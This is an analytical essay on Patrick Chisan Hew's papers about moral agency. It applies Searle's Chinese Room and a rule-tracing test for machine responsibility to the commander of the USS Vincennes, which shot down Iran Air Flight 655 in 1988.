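# Patrick Chisan Hew on the combat commander's moral agency: the Vincennes incident as a Chinese Room

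## The paper's question and the 2014 argument behind it

Patrick Chisan Hew's *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2016, is about the ethics of designing military equipment. It focuses on the command and control system, which is the command center and everything in it that a commander uses to see the battle and give orders. On a warship, the command center is the combat information center, where the crew read sensor data off displays and direct the weapons. Hew asks how the design of such a system could undermine the commander's moral agency, which is roughly the standing of someone who can deserve praise or blame. He answers that the system can make the commander handle symbols without understanding what they mean, or can deny the commander the means to check that the symbols are true.

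The test case is the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser that shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, on 3 July 1988, killing 290 people. Hew cares about the commander's standing because US military doctrine commits the armed forces to keeping "legal and moral authority" in their operations. He asserts, without much argument, that a force may have moral authority only if its commanders do.

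Hew is a mathematician at the Defence Science and Technology Group, the research organisation of Australia's Department of Defence. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's profile *Patrick Hew*, he joined the department in 2000 with a doctorate in mathematics and intelligent information processing systems, and has since worked in areas including air and missile defence, electronic warfare and submarine operations. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) describes his field as operations analysis, which compares military options and often starts with quick calculations, such as how many aircraft it takes to keep a patrol in the air at some distance from base. His papers on ethics carry a notice that the opinions are his alone and not necessarily the department's.

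### What Hew means by a moral agent

An agent, for Hew, is anything that can act in the world. That is a very low bar, and a mousetrap clears it. A moral agent is an agent worthy of praise for what it does, and so one that others can hold morally responsible for it. ("Praise" is his shorthand for praise or blame.)

The definition belongs to what the philosopher Kenneth Himma called the "standard view" of moral agency. Hew adopts this view without claiming that it is correct, because he wants precise terms for his argument and a starting point that moral philosophers will recognise. He also notes that it roughly fits the view of Aristotle, who in the *Nicomachean Ethics* reserved praise and blame for voluntary acts and counted acts done under compulsion or through ignorance as involuntary. Some writers on military robots say that a moral agent must also be able to suffer. Hew sets that requirement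 aside because his argument doesn't need it.

The argument relies on the distinction between a necessary and a sufficient condition. Holding a ticket is necessary for winning a lottery but not sufficient, because most people with tickets win nothing. Someone who knows only the necessary condition can rule out people without tickets, but cannot conclude that any ticket holder has won.

A sufficient condition for moral agency would identify what makes an agent worthy of praise. Hew remarks in 2014 that this is perhaps *the* question of moral philosophy, and in 2016 he calls the task of finding such a condition apparently intractable. So he proposes necessary conditions and looks for agents that fail them. An agent that fails even one is not a moral agent, but an agent that passes them all may still fall short in some way that nobody has thought of. Hew can therefore tell a designer which features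 of a system would disqualify the commander, but he can't certify that a commander who works without those features is a moral agent. He acknowledges this limit and describes it as a gap in normative ethics, which has ways to deny moral agency but none to affirm it.

### Searle's Chinese Room

The 2016 paper's subtitle calls the Vincennes incident a "Chinese Room", after a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025). Searle was answering a claim about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but any human reader will answer that he didn't. Schank's programs could give that sort of answer too, because they stored general information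 about restaurants. Some people in the field concluded that the machine literally understood the story.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, tests that conclusion by imagining himself doing the computer's job. He is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which looks like squiggles to him because he knows no Chinese. People outside pass in a second batch, with English rules for matching its symbols to those of the first. They then pass in a third batch, with more English rules for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back. He can follow all of these rules by looking at the shapes of the characters. He does not know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he returns "answers" and the English rules "the program".

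In time Searle gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. For contrast, he supposes that the same people also give him stories and questions in English. To people outside, his answers in the two languages seem equally good, but he understands only the English.

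The man in the room has everything that the program could give a computer, but he doesn't understand the stories at all. Searle concluded that running a program is never sufficient by itself for understanding, because a computer handles symbols by their form alone (syntactic processing), and form alone doesn't yield meaning. He was arguing against "strong AI", his name for the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying minds. He also accepted that a machine could think, since he counted brains as machines and held that anything with the same causal powers as a brain could think too.

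*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed Searle's paper with 27 commentaries, and the argument has been disputed ever since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates a narrow conclusion, that programming a computer can't give it real understanding of language, from a broad one, that human minds are not computer-like information processors. Hew needs only something near the narrow conclusion, and he accepts it without defending it against the many replies. In his simplified version of the story, a man called John has baskets of cards, an input slot, an output slot and one English rulebook. Hew is interested in the person in the room, whom Searle put there to make a point about computers.

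### Tracing the rules back

Hew came to the commander's moral agency through earlier work on machines. In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2014), he asked whether a robot could be responsible for what it does, and answered with a procedure for tracing where its behavior comes from.

Hew's argument starts with a mousetrap. The trap follows a rule that people gave it, which is to keep monitoring the pressure on the trigger and release when the pressure passes a threshold. Hew takes it as obvious that the trap deserves no praise for catching the mouse, and that the people who designed, built, armed and placed it share all of the responsibility. He adds that if a mousetrap could be a moral agent, so could anything that goes from sensing to acting without a person in between, even the valve that refills a toilet tank.

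The general criterion extends this to systems whose rules come from other systems:

1. Take a system $S_0$ and list whatever supplied it with its rules.
2. For each supplier $S_1$, list whatever supplied *its* rules, and carry on in the same way. The result is a set of chains $S_0, S_1, S_2, \dots$, which branch wherever a system has several suppliers.
3. Follow each chain until it reaches a human who stands outside all the systems before that point. In symbols, look for a finite $n$ such that $S_{n+1}$ is a human external to $S_0, \dots, S_n$.
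4. If every chain reaches such a human, $S_0$ is not a moral agent, and the humans at the ends of the chains are responsible for it.

For the mousetrap the search is over at once. $S_1$ is already a person, so $n = 0$.

A machine learning system takes one more step. Let $S_0$ be the program that turns inputs into outputs, for instance one that sorts photographs. Nobody wrote its rules by hand, and they change with experience. A learning procedure, $S_1$, makes these changes but does not itself change. People wrote that procedure, so $S_2$ is a programmer and $n = 1$. Hew analyzes other candidates the same way. Self-modifying code has a section that does the modifying, and in the examples he knew, that section never changed. Evolutionary computing breeds and culls candidate solutions under rules of growth and selection that a programmer wrote.

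Hew thinks Aristotle had much the same idea. Aristotle wrote that an act is compulsory when its "moving principle" lies outside the agent and the agent contributes nothing, as when the wind carries someone off. Hew interprets "moving principle" as "rules".

A system could escape the criterion if even one of its chains never reached an outside human. The promising way to do this is a loop, in which a system late in the chain rewrites the rules of an earlier one, which in turn supplies the later one, so the search never ends. Hew called this "beyond the horizon of foreseeable technologies". He thought neural networks might offer a path to it, though not if their settings came from training that people had applied.

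Hew also applies the loop to human beings. A sane adult has been given rules by parents, teachers and employers, all of them humans other than herself, and the criterion would be useless if it denied moral agency to everyone who had learned rules from others. Hew therefore counts her among the suppliers of her own rules. One of her chains then runs from her to herself without end, so the criterion doesn't apply. As always, this means only that the criterion doesn't rule out her moral agency, not that she has it.

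This exemption is the weakest part of the argument. Hew proposes it because the criterion ought to agree with the ordinary view of sane adults, but that does not show that a sane adult supplies her own rules while a learning program does not. His best reason is that she can revise the way she arrives at her rules, whereas the program's way of learning stays as its programmer left it. That difference is real, but much now depends on the word "supplied", which the paper never defines. Suppose a program learns to forecast rain from a century of weather records. If the weather counts as having supplied some of its rules, one of its chains ends in the weather and the program meets the criterion. To exclude it, Hew has to say that the learning procedure supplied the rules and the weather was only input, but someone could describe a person's upbringing in the same terms.

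The reviewers of the 2014 paper also worried that if a person builds a machine that builds a better machine, and so on for a huge number of generations, the first builder's responsibility might dwindle away. Hew replies that if the last machine is a mousetrap, it is the same mousetrap however many machines came before it, and somebody still has to answer for it. For the case where nobody could predict the last machine, he imagines a person switching on a single machine whose product is unpredictable. That person seems fully responsible for whatever it produces, and it would be odd for the responsibility to shrink if they later learned that the machine contained a thousand generations of machines.

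The reply works against the objection about the number of generations, but less well against the one about unpredictability itself. Unpredictability concerned the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that machines that learn may do things for which it would be unjust to blame their makers or users, and then there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame. Hew answers that individual people choose to build and use unpredictable machines, and take on the responsibility when they do. That may be right, but showing that a machine has no responsibility doesn't show that some human has all of it, and in the passage Hew quotes, Aristotle allows ignorance as an excuse. Step 4 of the procedure doesn't cover what the humans at the ends of the chains could have known.

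The forecast about foreseeable technologies reflects what was foreseeable in 2014. *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the AI company Anthropic was saying its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's new code. In *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, Anthropic says that people still supply the goals in engineering work but no longer need to supply the method, and that no AI system can yet design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. By Hew's test, the chains are now longer but still end in humans, because they run back through earlier models to the first Claude, whose code people wrote themselves.

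The criterion requires the human at the end of a chain to be *external* to the systems before it. Hew included the word to cover systems that have a person inside them. His example is someone waiting in ambush for a mouse. This person does what a mousetrap does, and may deserve the praise for it if they act freely, but perhaps not if they are coerced. The 2014 paper does not pursue the question further. The 2016 paper asks about a commander who is not coerced but sits inside a command and control system and passes symbols from input to output by rule, much as the trap does.

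### The debate around the two papers

Hew's 2014 paper addresses more than twenty earlier proposals about the responsibility of machines by name. The closest to his own view came from Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, who argued in 2008 that a designer keeps some moral responsibility even for a machine that can modify its own table of rules. Hew agrees, and also argues that with foreseeable technologies the part of the table that does the modifying stays fixed, so the machine has no share of the responsibility.

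In the 2016 paper, Hew writes that nobody had yet carefully examined the resemblance between a commander and the man in the Chinese Room. But he finds support in Royakkers and van Est, who wrote in 2010 about "cubicle warriors", people who control military robots from behind a screen. They argued that nobody can reasonably hold such operators responsible for what they do, partly because the screen shows them too clean a picture of the fighting.

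## The argument: when a commander is like the man in the room

Hew puts a commander in John's place. The room becomes the command center, and the cards become the symbols on the battle display, such as the standard US military icons for aircraft, ships and units. The output slot becomes the control panel. The rulebook becomes the rules that the commander has memorized and carries out by rote or habit, since nobody in a command center consults an actual book. Hew thinks the comparison fits air combat and missile defense especially well.

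Hew's example of a rule is "If ⌂ moves inside the circle, then set flag to true". Someone could follow it perfectly without knowing whether the symbol stands for an airliner or a missile, or what happens in the world once the flag is true.

One large difference between the two men is that John never learned Chinese, while a commander has learned what the symbols on the display stand for. The commander is more like an English speaker who copies out an English letter shape by shape, too hurried to read it. So the comparison can show only that a system might lead commanders to stop understanding their displays, not that they are unable to understand them. Hew thinks this could happen for short periods and without anyone intending it.

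### Why the display shows symbols

An extended human sensor, in Hew's terms, shows people what they would perceive if they stood where the sensor is. A video camera, for example, measures light and presents it as though it had entered the viewer's own eyes. An object-inferencing sensor instead applies an algorithm to its measurements to infer that an object exists and what it is like. Radar, for example, sends out radio energy, and its software registers an object when the returning energy is concentrated enough in space, time and frequency. The commander receives a conclusion ("something is here, moving this way"), which may be mistaken, and the display needs a symbol to show it.

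A sensor is object-inferencing because of its algorithm, not its hardware. Hew notes that a digital camera becomes an object-inferencing sensor when it has face-detection software. By the same reasoning, a radar that displayed its raw echoes would leave the inferring to the operator. Object-inferencing sensors are especially common in air operations because radar can sense things farther away than cameras can, so commanders in air defense must rely heavily on symbols.

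### Condition one: understanding the symbols

Hew's first condition is that a commander must process information at the level of meaning to be a moral agent. His argument has three premises:

1. John, when he does a computer's job, has no mind.
2. Nothing can be a moral agent without having a mind.
3. A commander who processes the symbols on a display purely by their form is in John's position.

Such a commander is therefore not a moral agent, and a system that makes a commander work this way undermines the commander's moral agency.

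The first premise comes from Searle. Hew also reuses his mousetrap argument to claim that if John were a moral agent merely because he passes out the right cards, a thermostat and a car's cruise control would be moral agents too.

The conclusion applies to praise as well as blame. If the drill happens to produce the right order, a commander who followed it without understanding deserves no credit, even though an observer would have seen nothing wrong. Hew therefore presents his argument as a challenge to the "Moral Turing Test", which Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed in 2000. They suggested that a robot might count as a moral agent if its behavior was indistinguishable from a moral person's. Five years later, Allen and other colleagues gave up the test as a criterion for genuine moral agency.

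As in 2014, Hew compares his condition with what Aristotle says about compulsion. The rulebook is John's "moving principle". John moves the cards, but he contributed nothing to the rules, and the rules explain the room's answers. Hew says that Aristotle might not have reached the same position.

John might contribute something to what he does. Unlike someone carried off by the wind, he moves his own hands, and nothing in the story stops him from putting the cards down. A commander who follows the rules out of habit contributes something even more clearly, because people build habits through their own repeated actions. Yet Hew says that his conclusion holds "even more strongly" for such a commander, which makes sense if the trouble is mindlessness.

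### Condition two: checking that the symbols are true

Hew's second condition is that a commander who works from symbols must be able to confirm that they represent the battle truthfully. A commander might understand every symbol on the display and still have no way to find out whether any of them is true. The commander must also be able to confirm that the symbols sent out through the control panel truthfully represent the actual consequences.

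In practice, Hew asks only that the commander be able to confirm that the sensor is working and that the crew are using it in a way that people have good reason to trust. If the crew are using it in unusual atmospheric conditions, for example, someone should already have cleared that use through modelling, simulation or field trials. A working radar can still produce a false symbol in approved conditions, and a commander misled by that symbol would pass this test. Hew acknowledges that the test may not be sufficient.

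An example from Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* shows why the conditions of use matter. Researchers trained a neural network to tell wolves from dogs, and it learned to do so from the background, because the wolves in its training pictures were more likely to be on snow. Software like this can do well on similar pictures but mistake a dog on snow for a wolf.

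Hew admits that he hasn't deduced this condition from the Chinese Room. John doesn't understand his cards, while this commander can read the display as if it were in plain English and lacks only the means to check it. Hew draws a parallel with Aristotle, who says that people who are ignorant through their own fault still deserve punishment. Aristotle mentions doubled penalties for drunkenness, because the drunkard had the power not to get drunk, and says that careless people likewise had the power to take care. A commander who could have checked the sensors and chose not to has chosen to be ignorant, and is accountable for that choice. But if the designers provided no way to check, the commander never had the power to take care.

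Hew goes too far when he adds that commanders make "a positive choice" to be ignorant if they give the symbols meanings that diverge from reality. People can misread symbols without choosing to.

Someone might also object that ignorance can excuse people without removing their moral agency. If a pharmacy mislabels a bottle and a nurse injects the wrong drug, she is still a moral agent in the ordinary sense, even if nobody should blame her for the death. Hew can reply that his definition ties moral agency to being worthy of praise or blame for an action, so the nurse lacks it for the poisoning but has it for the rest of her day's work. This reply makes losing moral agency much less dramatic than it sounds, since it then means having a good excuse for a particular act.

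### Does John lack a mind?

Objections to the argument can be drawn from work on the Chinese Room and on responsibility in war, though that work was not about Hew. One is that the first premise is false of John as a person. The man in Searle's room has a mind and understands English; he just doesn't understand Chinese. The comparison with a thermostat has the same flaw, since John could wonder what the cards meant or refuse to go on, and a thermostat could do neither.

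Hew's best reply lies in his phrase "John-as-computer". He seems to mean John only insofar as he carries out the program, and John's mind contributes no understanding of the conversation to that job. But the argument is safer if it makes no claim about minds at all:

1. People are responsible for what they do to others only if they know what they are doing, or ought to know.
2. A commander who handles symbols purely by their form doesn't know what they are doing to the people the symbols stand for.
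3. So the commander is not responsible for what happens to those people, unless the commander ought to have known.

This version survives the objection. It also avoids most of the dispute about Searle, because John wouldn't understand Chinese even if a computer running the same program did. Aristotle also gives it better support, since he thinks people can be excused because they don't know what they are doing, or to whom. One of his examples is a mother who mistakes her son for an enemy.

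However, the new version proves less than the old one. Commanders remain responsible for whatever they do know, and a commander who orders a missile launch usually knows that it is a missile. The conditions about meaning and checking also become two parts of one requirement about knowledge, and the exception for what the commander ought to have known could be large.

### What if the team understands?

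According to the systems reply, a famous answer to Searle, John is only part of a larger system that understands Chinese as a whole. Searle replied that adding the room's contents to John changes nothing, since they don't understand Chinese either. The National Humanities Center's *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (2009) contrasts Searle's response with theories on which a system can do more than the sum of its parts. One such theory is that of the philosopher Andy Clark, who treats some systems outside the brain as part of human thinking.

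The systems reply is more plausible for a command team than for a room full of cards, because the other members of the team are people. One sailor might know how high an aircraft is flying and another which flights are due, and together they could work out what neither could alone. Hutchins (2008) argues that inferences, decisions and judgements are often better understood as properties of a whole "distributed cognitive system" than of any individual in it, and urges care in attributing cognitive processes to those individuals.

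Hew doesn't discuss the possibility that a team understands something its commander doesn't, but he has a good reply available. He is asking about the person who gives the order. If the team understands that an aircraft is harmless and the commander receives only another symbol, the system has failed the commander in just the way Hew describes. He doesn't need to deny that teams can understand things. This reply leaves open whether a team could deserve blame when no single member does.

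### Blame for an earlier choice

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) also uses a thermostat, but to make nearly the opposite point. Wood imagines setting an office thermostat to 72°F and forgetting that a colleague with a medical condition, who may fall ill in a cold room, is coming to a meeting. The thermostat can't take the colleague's health into account, so the failure belongs to the person who set it, who had control of the temperature. Similarly, a commander might act like a thermostat during a battle and still be to blame for an earlier choice, such as accepting the system without asking how it could fail, or skipping the checks.

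Wood applies this reasoning to weapons that pick their own targets. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can't tell tanks from farm machinery. The people who deploy it can keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. Wood argues that competent people who set such limits in advance remain responsible for the weapon, even if nobody can intervene after launch.

In the 2026 chapter *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler takes the stricter view that responsibility follows authority. A captain who is asleep during a negligent collision, for example, still loses her command. As machines leave less time for decisions in battle, responsibility moves "upstream" to the people who write the rules of engagement and authorize the system. Filler also holds that commanders who can't explain when and why a system is reliable haven't earned the authority to delegate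 lethal action to it. This is close to Hew's condition about checking, but Hew says that a commander without the means to check loses moral agency, while Filler says that a commander who authorizes a system without understanding it has failed in command.

Hew can accept part of this objection, since his own use of Aristotle holds commanders accountable for checks they could have made but didn't. He could also reply that a captain doesn't usually choose the ship's radar and displays, and can hardly decline to use them under attack. A navy may also have good reasons to remove a captain who deserves no moral blame. Even so, the objection narrows his result considerably, because commanders escape responsibility only if they had no reasonable chance, during the battle or before it, to find out what the system could get wrong.

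### Similar conclusions by other routes

Royakkers and van Est based their conclusion about "cubicle warriors" on psychology, arguing that fighting through a screen leads operators to dehumanize the enemy and so lose full awareness of what they are doing. Hew agrees only if the operator works solely from symbols whose meaning the system has suppressed. Many drone operators don't, because they watch video, which comes from an extended human sensor. Filler writes that long hours of high-definition surveillance often produce a kind of intimacy with the target instead of detachment.

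Schwarz starts from an account of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which requires people to see themselves as moral agents, to know enough about what they are doing and to make decisions in a way that is their own. Schwarz doubts that people who supervise AI-enabled weapons can meet these requirements, because they tend to trust the machine too readily, can't see how it reached its recommendation and have too little time. The knowledge requirement is close to Hew's condition about checking, but the point about time adds to that condition, since a check is no use to someone who doesn't have time to finish it.

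Wood comes closest to the condition about meaning. Although he defends weapons that act within limits set in advance, he worries about software that recommends targets to people. He thinks people who simply defer to it stop acting as agents and become "meat-robots pressing buttons".

### From machines to commanders

*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* tests for moral agency by tracing rules back to the humans who supplied them. Suppose a commander, $S_0$, follows a memorized drill. Officers wrote the drill, instructors taught it and engineers designed the display it refers to. All of these people are external to the commander, so the search ends at $n = 0$, as it did for the mousetrap. The test therefore seems to imply that the commander is not a moral agent and that the officers, instructors and engineers hold the responsibility.

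But in 2014 Hew also said that sane adults supply their own rules, so the test doesn't apply to them, and a commander is presumably a sane adult. The two papers are consistent only if the test applies to one task at a time. A commander may supply many of the rules she lives by and still have contributed nothing to the rules for this display. That is a reasonable solution, but Hew doesn't state it explicitly, and it requires asking how much the commander contributed to each drill.

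The condition about checking has no counterpart in the earlier paper. In 2014 Hew drew on Aristotle's account of compulsion but not his account of ignorance. He was writing about machines, and the question of what someone ought to have known doesn't apply to a machine like a mousetrap.

He also became less definite about who takes on the responsibility. The 2014 procedure gave all of it to the humans at the ends of the chains, but didn't address how to divide it among them. In 2016 Hew says only that it could "potentially" go to those who put the commander in that situation, for example by designing, authorizing or building the system. He knows of no established procedure for apportioning it. He tentatively suggests that some systems should be "accountable at all times", meaning that at any moment someone could say who is responsible and for how much. The shares might depend on which parts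 of the system each person can inspect or change, and on how often they can intervene. Hew doesn't say how to weigh these factors against each other. An engineer, for example, may be able to change almost everything about a display, but only before the ship sails, while the captain can change very little but can intervene many times during a battle.

Filler holds developers responsible for foreseeable flaws in the design, operators for their judgement in context, commanders for authorizing the system's use, and states for the laws that govern it. This division doesn't settle what happens to a commander's share of responsibility when the commander can't bear it. But when the military has deliberately reduced soldiers' capacity for judgement through biotechnology, Filler says that responsibility moves up the chain of command and ultimately to the state. Hew could argue that a display that keeps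 a commander from thinking about meaning is a similar case.

The people higher up have to meet the same conditions. An engineer may have written one piece of software to a specification without knowing what it was for, and an official may have approved the system based on test reports they couldn't check. Hew can rule these people out one at a time, as he did the commander, but he can't confirm that anyone else is a moral agent, because his conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For the same reason, he can't say what would restore John's moral agency. In 2014 he could claim that humans kept full responsibility for their machines, because his test was about machines. Once humans can fail the test too, he can no longer claim this, and the "responsibility gap" that he rejected for learning machines could reappear among the people who design, approve and command a warship.

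## The case: what the record of the Vincennes shootdown shows

Hew's main source for the shootdown is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty wrote it within four weeks, using the crew's testimony and tapes from the ship's computers. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added endorsements in which they disagreed on some important points.

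The Vincennes carried Aegis, the US Navy's combined radar, computer and missile system. Its captain, Will Rogers, was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late. Airlines shared the airport with the Iranian military. Times below are Iranian time, distances are in nautical miles, and altitudes come from the ship's data.

| Time | Distance from ship | Altitude | Event |
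|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | just after takeoff | The ship's radar detects the airliner. |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 ft | A crew member reports a military transponder reply and a possible F-14 fighter. |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 ft | Rogers tells his superior that he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 ft | Rogers holds fire. Radio warnings continue, without an answer. |
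| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Crew members soon begin telling Rogers that the aircraft is descending. |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 ft | Rogers fires two missiles, which hit at 8 miles and 13,500 ft. |

Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time his forward gun jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, which threw books and loose equipment around the combat information center. He kept his display on the boats and relied on the anti-air warfare officer beside him for information about the aircraft.

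### From the commander's mind to the crew's messages

Hew first expected to find that the design of the combat information center had made Rogers and his team handle information purely by its form. He found this extremely hard to diagnose because it is difficult to know what is going on in someone else's mind, which philosophers call the problem of other minds. So he turned to the messages that passed between people and machines. A sender turns meaning into symbols ("down conversion"), and the receiver has to recover the meaning from them ("up conversion"). Hew suggests that up conversion sometimes failed on the Vincennes. His three examples come from a 1996 chapter by the psychologist Gary Klein, who listed 15 difficulties that led to the shootdown. Klein thought all three had a high impact.

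The first hypothesis was about the commander, but the second could be true even if he was thinking hard about the meaning of everything he heard. Evidence for the second hypothesis therefore doesn't show that Rogers failed Hew's first condition, which is about meaning.

### The reply from the wrong aircraft

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers. Only military aircraft send Mode II replies, while both civilian and military aircraft can send Mode III. Flight 655 sent only Mode III. But at 10:20 the crew member responsible for identification saw a Mode II reply on his IFF unit, with a code that US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. He announced on the ship's internal voice circuit that the aircraft might be an F-14.

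The likely cause is that the unit kept accepting replies from the airport at Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew on toward the ship. The unit accepted replies from one area at a time, and the operator had to move that area by hand to follow an aircraft. Fogarty concluded from the data that the operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and stayed on that setting for almost 90 seconds. Radio signals were traveling unusually far over the water that morning, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered.

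Hew calls this plausible speculation that was never officially confirmed. He is a little too cautious about the 90 seconds, which Fogarty gives as a result of his team's analysis. But the source of the reply is uncertain, since Fogarty says only that a parked military aircraft "could have" sent it, and Crist says that nobody can verify where it came from.

In Hew's account, the display put the symbol for an inbound aircraft next to the symbol for a military one, and the two merged into an inbound military aircraft that didn't exist. He calls this a syntactic process, but the ship's data suggest that a person merged them. The combat system never attached a Mode II reply to Flight 655, although some of the crew remembered seeing one on their consoles. The operator connected a reply on his separate IFF unit with the aircraft he had selected, and a colleague then labeled the aircraft "F-14" on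 one of the large screens in front of the commanders.

The operator knew what the code meant and what an F-14 was, even if, as Hew could answer, he matched the code to the wrong aircraft only because his equipment presented them together. His mistake was about which aircraft had replied. John, in the Chinese Room, couldn't make that mistake, because he doesn't know that his cards refer to anything.

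The example is more relevant to Hew's second condition, about checking. Nothing in the released report suggests that Rogers could have seen from his seat where the IFF unit was listening, but his crew did have ways to check. The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again after the announcement and got only Mode III. This was a reason to doubt that the aircraft was an F-14, though not proof that it was civilian. The coordinator still became convinced that it was an F-14. The crew also looked for the flight in the airline schedule and missed it. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, attributes this partly to the dark room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure.

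Crowe denied that the Mode II error was critical. He argued that without it the aircraft would have kept its first label, "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have acted the same way. An attacker could send a civilian reply or none at all, and Iranian fighters had sent none during a battle that April. If Crowe is right, the error in Hew's first example made little difference to the outcome. But Crist thought the announcement had convinced the key people in the air defense team, and people who are sure they are tracking a fighter may interpret later reports differently.

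### The reused track number

A combat system gives each object it detects a track number, so that people and machines can refer to it. Hew's second example is a mix-up of these numbers. The fullest account is by Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis for which the author, a US Air Force captain, interviewed Rogers:

1. The Vincennes labeled Flight 655 as track 4474. The USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, labeled the same aircraft 4131, and the ships shared their tracks over a data link.
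2. Aegis matched the two tracks and kept the number 4131. It did not alert the crew to the change.
3. Another American ship happened to give the number 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. A British ship then joined the data link and brought this track with it.
4. With the airliner 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Somebody typed in the four digits instead of selecting the inbound aircraft on the screen, and read out the movements of the A-6, which was descending fast from 12,000 feet.

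Rogers meant the approaching aircraft, but the operator looked up a string of digits. Hew compares the old number to what programmers call a dangling pointer, a reference that no longer leads to its intended target. If this happened, it is a much better example than the IFF reply, because the operator would have handled a symbol by its form alone.

Fogarty's timeline gives the story some support. At 10:22 an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Yet Fogarty also found that no track crossover had occurred, on the grounds that the number 4131 had never belonged to two aircraft at once. That doesn't contradict Dotterway, who claims that the number 4474 belonged to two aircraft, one after the other.

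Dotterway also plotted 18 altitudes that crew members remembered, separating those that roughly matched the ship's data from those that didn't. The first group showed a climb and the second a descent, as if the crew had been watching two aircraft. This is weak evidence, because memories chosen for matching a climbing aircraft will show a climb, whatever caused the others. The remembered speeds are more interesting. Two of the crew recalled about 450 knots, which fits the A-6 but not the airliner, then flying at about 380 knots.

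The timing counts against her explanation. The A-6's track disappeared from the ship's system by 10:23:45, 40 seconds after the operator selected it. According to Fogarty and Crowe, the altitudes that reached Rogers were correct until about that moment, and the false ones came afterward. A few of the crew remembered hearing of a descent earlier, so a glimpse of the A-6 might have given them the idea. But the A-6 can't have supplied the altitudes the crew called out in the last half minute.

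In *The Vincennes Incident*, Roberts and Dotterway (1995) offer the mix-up as only "one possible explanation" of the confusion, and Dotterway's thesis describes it as one small piece of a complex puzzle. Cox presents it as fact. Hew more cautiously writes that it "seems" to have happened, but his case study has two examples and so depends heavily on each.

### Other explanations of the false descent

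Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, and concluded that stress may have played a major role. In his view, the tactical information coordinator had probably unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment".

In *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (1992), Nancy Roberts, who supervised Dotterway's thesis, shows how this suggestion came to be treated as a finding. She reports that the medical team spent three days with the crew. Rogers's memoir quotes the team as calling it "highly implausible" that five or more people had all misread their displays in the same way. Five psychologists later told Congress that stress had clearly contributed, but they based this on the official report.

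The five people didn't have to make the same mistake independently, so the medical team's point is less damaging than it looks. The coordinator called out reports on the voice circuit at every opportunity, and by the end he was shouting. Crowe noted that three others supported the coordinator but may not have reached their conclusion on their own.

Fogarty also mentions a simpler possibility, which Hew doesn't use although it would support his argument. The coordinator may have called out only the range, which his listeners took for the altitude, or he may have swapped the two numbers on his own console. An aircraft that closed from 12 miles to 9 would then seem to drop from 12,000 feet to 9,000. Crist gives the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate this confusion would produce, and the coordinator remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. Mistaking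 a range for an altitude would be a clear case of failed up conversion. This explanation is a conjecture, however, and the coordinator recalled giving both range and altitude.

Rogers's anti-air warfare officer could have caught the error. His console showed that the aircraft was climbing, but he passed on the report of a descent without looking. He explained that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. Crist issued him a letter of censure. Crowe agreed that somebody should confirm such reports, but he didn't think the officer was culpable, and the Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn.

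Hew's account of avoidable ignorance seems to support Crist's view, but that view is harsh on this officer. Crowe estimated that only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

Some critics think the important choices came earlier. Cox describes Rogers as particularly aggressive and says he took the Vincennes into Iranian waters, against standing orders, after the boats fired near his helicopter. Some naval officers believed he had created his own predicament. If they were right, he was responsible for much of the danger before anyone misread a symbol. He was more restrained in the last few minutes. When his anti-air warfare officer asked to fire at 20 miles, Rogers waited because the ship had picked up no electronic emissions from a fighter.

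### Too little meaning, or a false story?

Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the combat system. The system had the altitude and the transponder code right, and people made the errors when they interpreted the data and talked to each other. A captain who behaved more like John, and mechanically followed a rule against firing at climbing aircraft that send only Mode III, might have spared the airliner. This makes the shootdown an odd illustration of the danger of handling symbols without understanding them, even though Hew can reply that he is asking who deserves praise or blame, not which method gets the best results.

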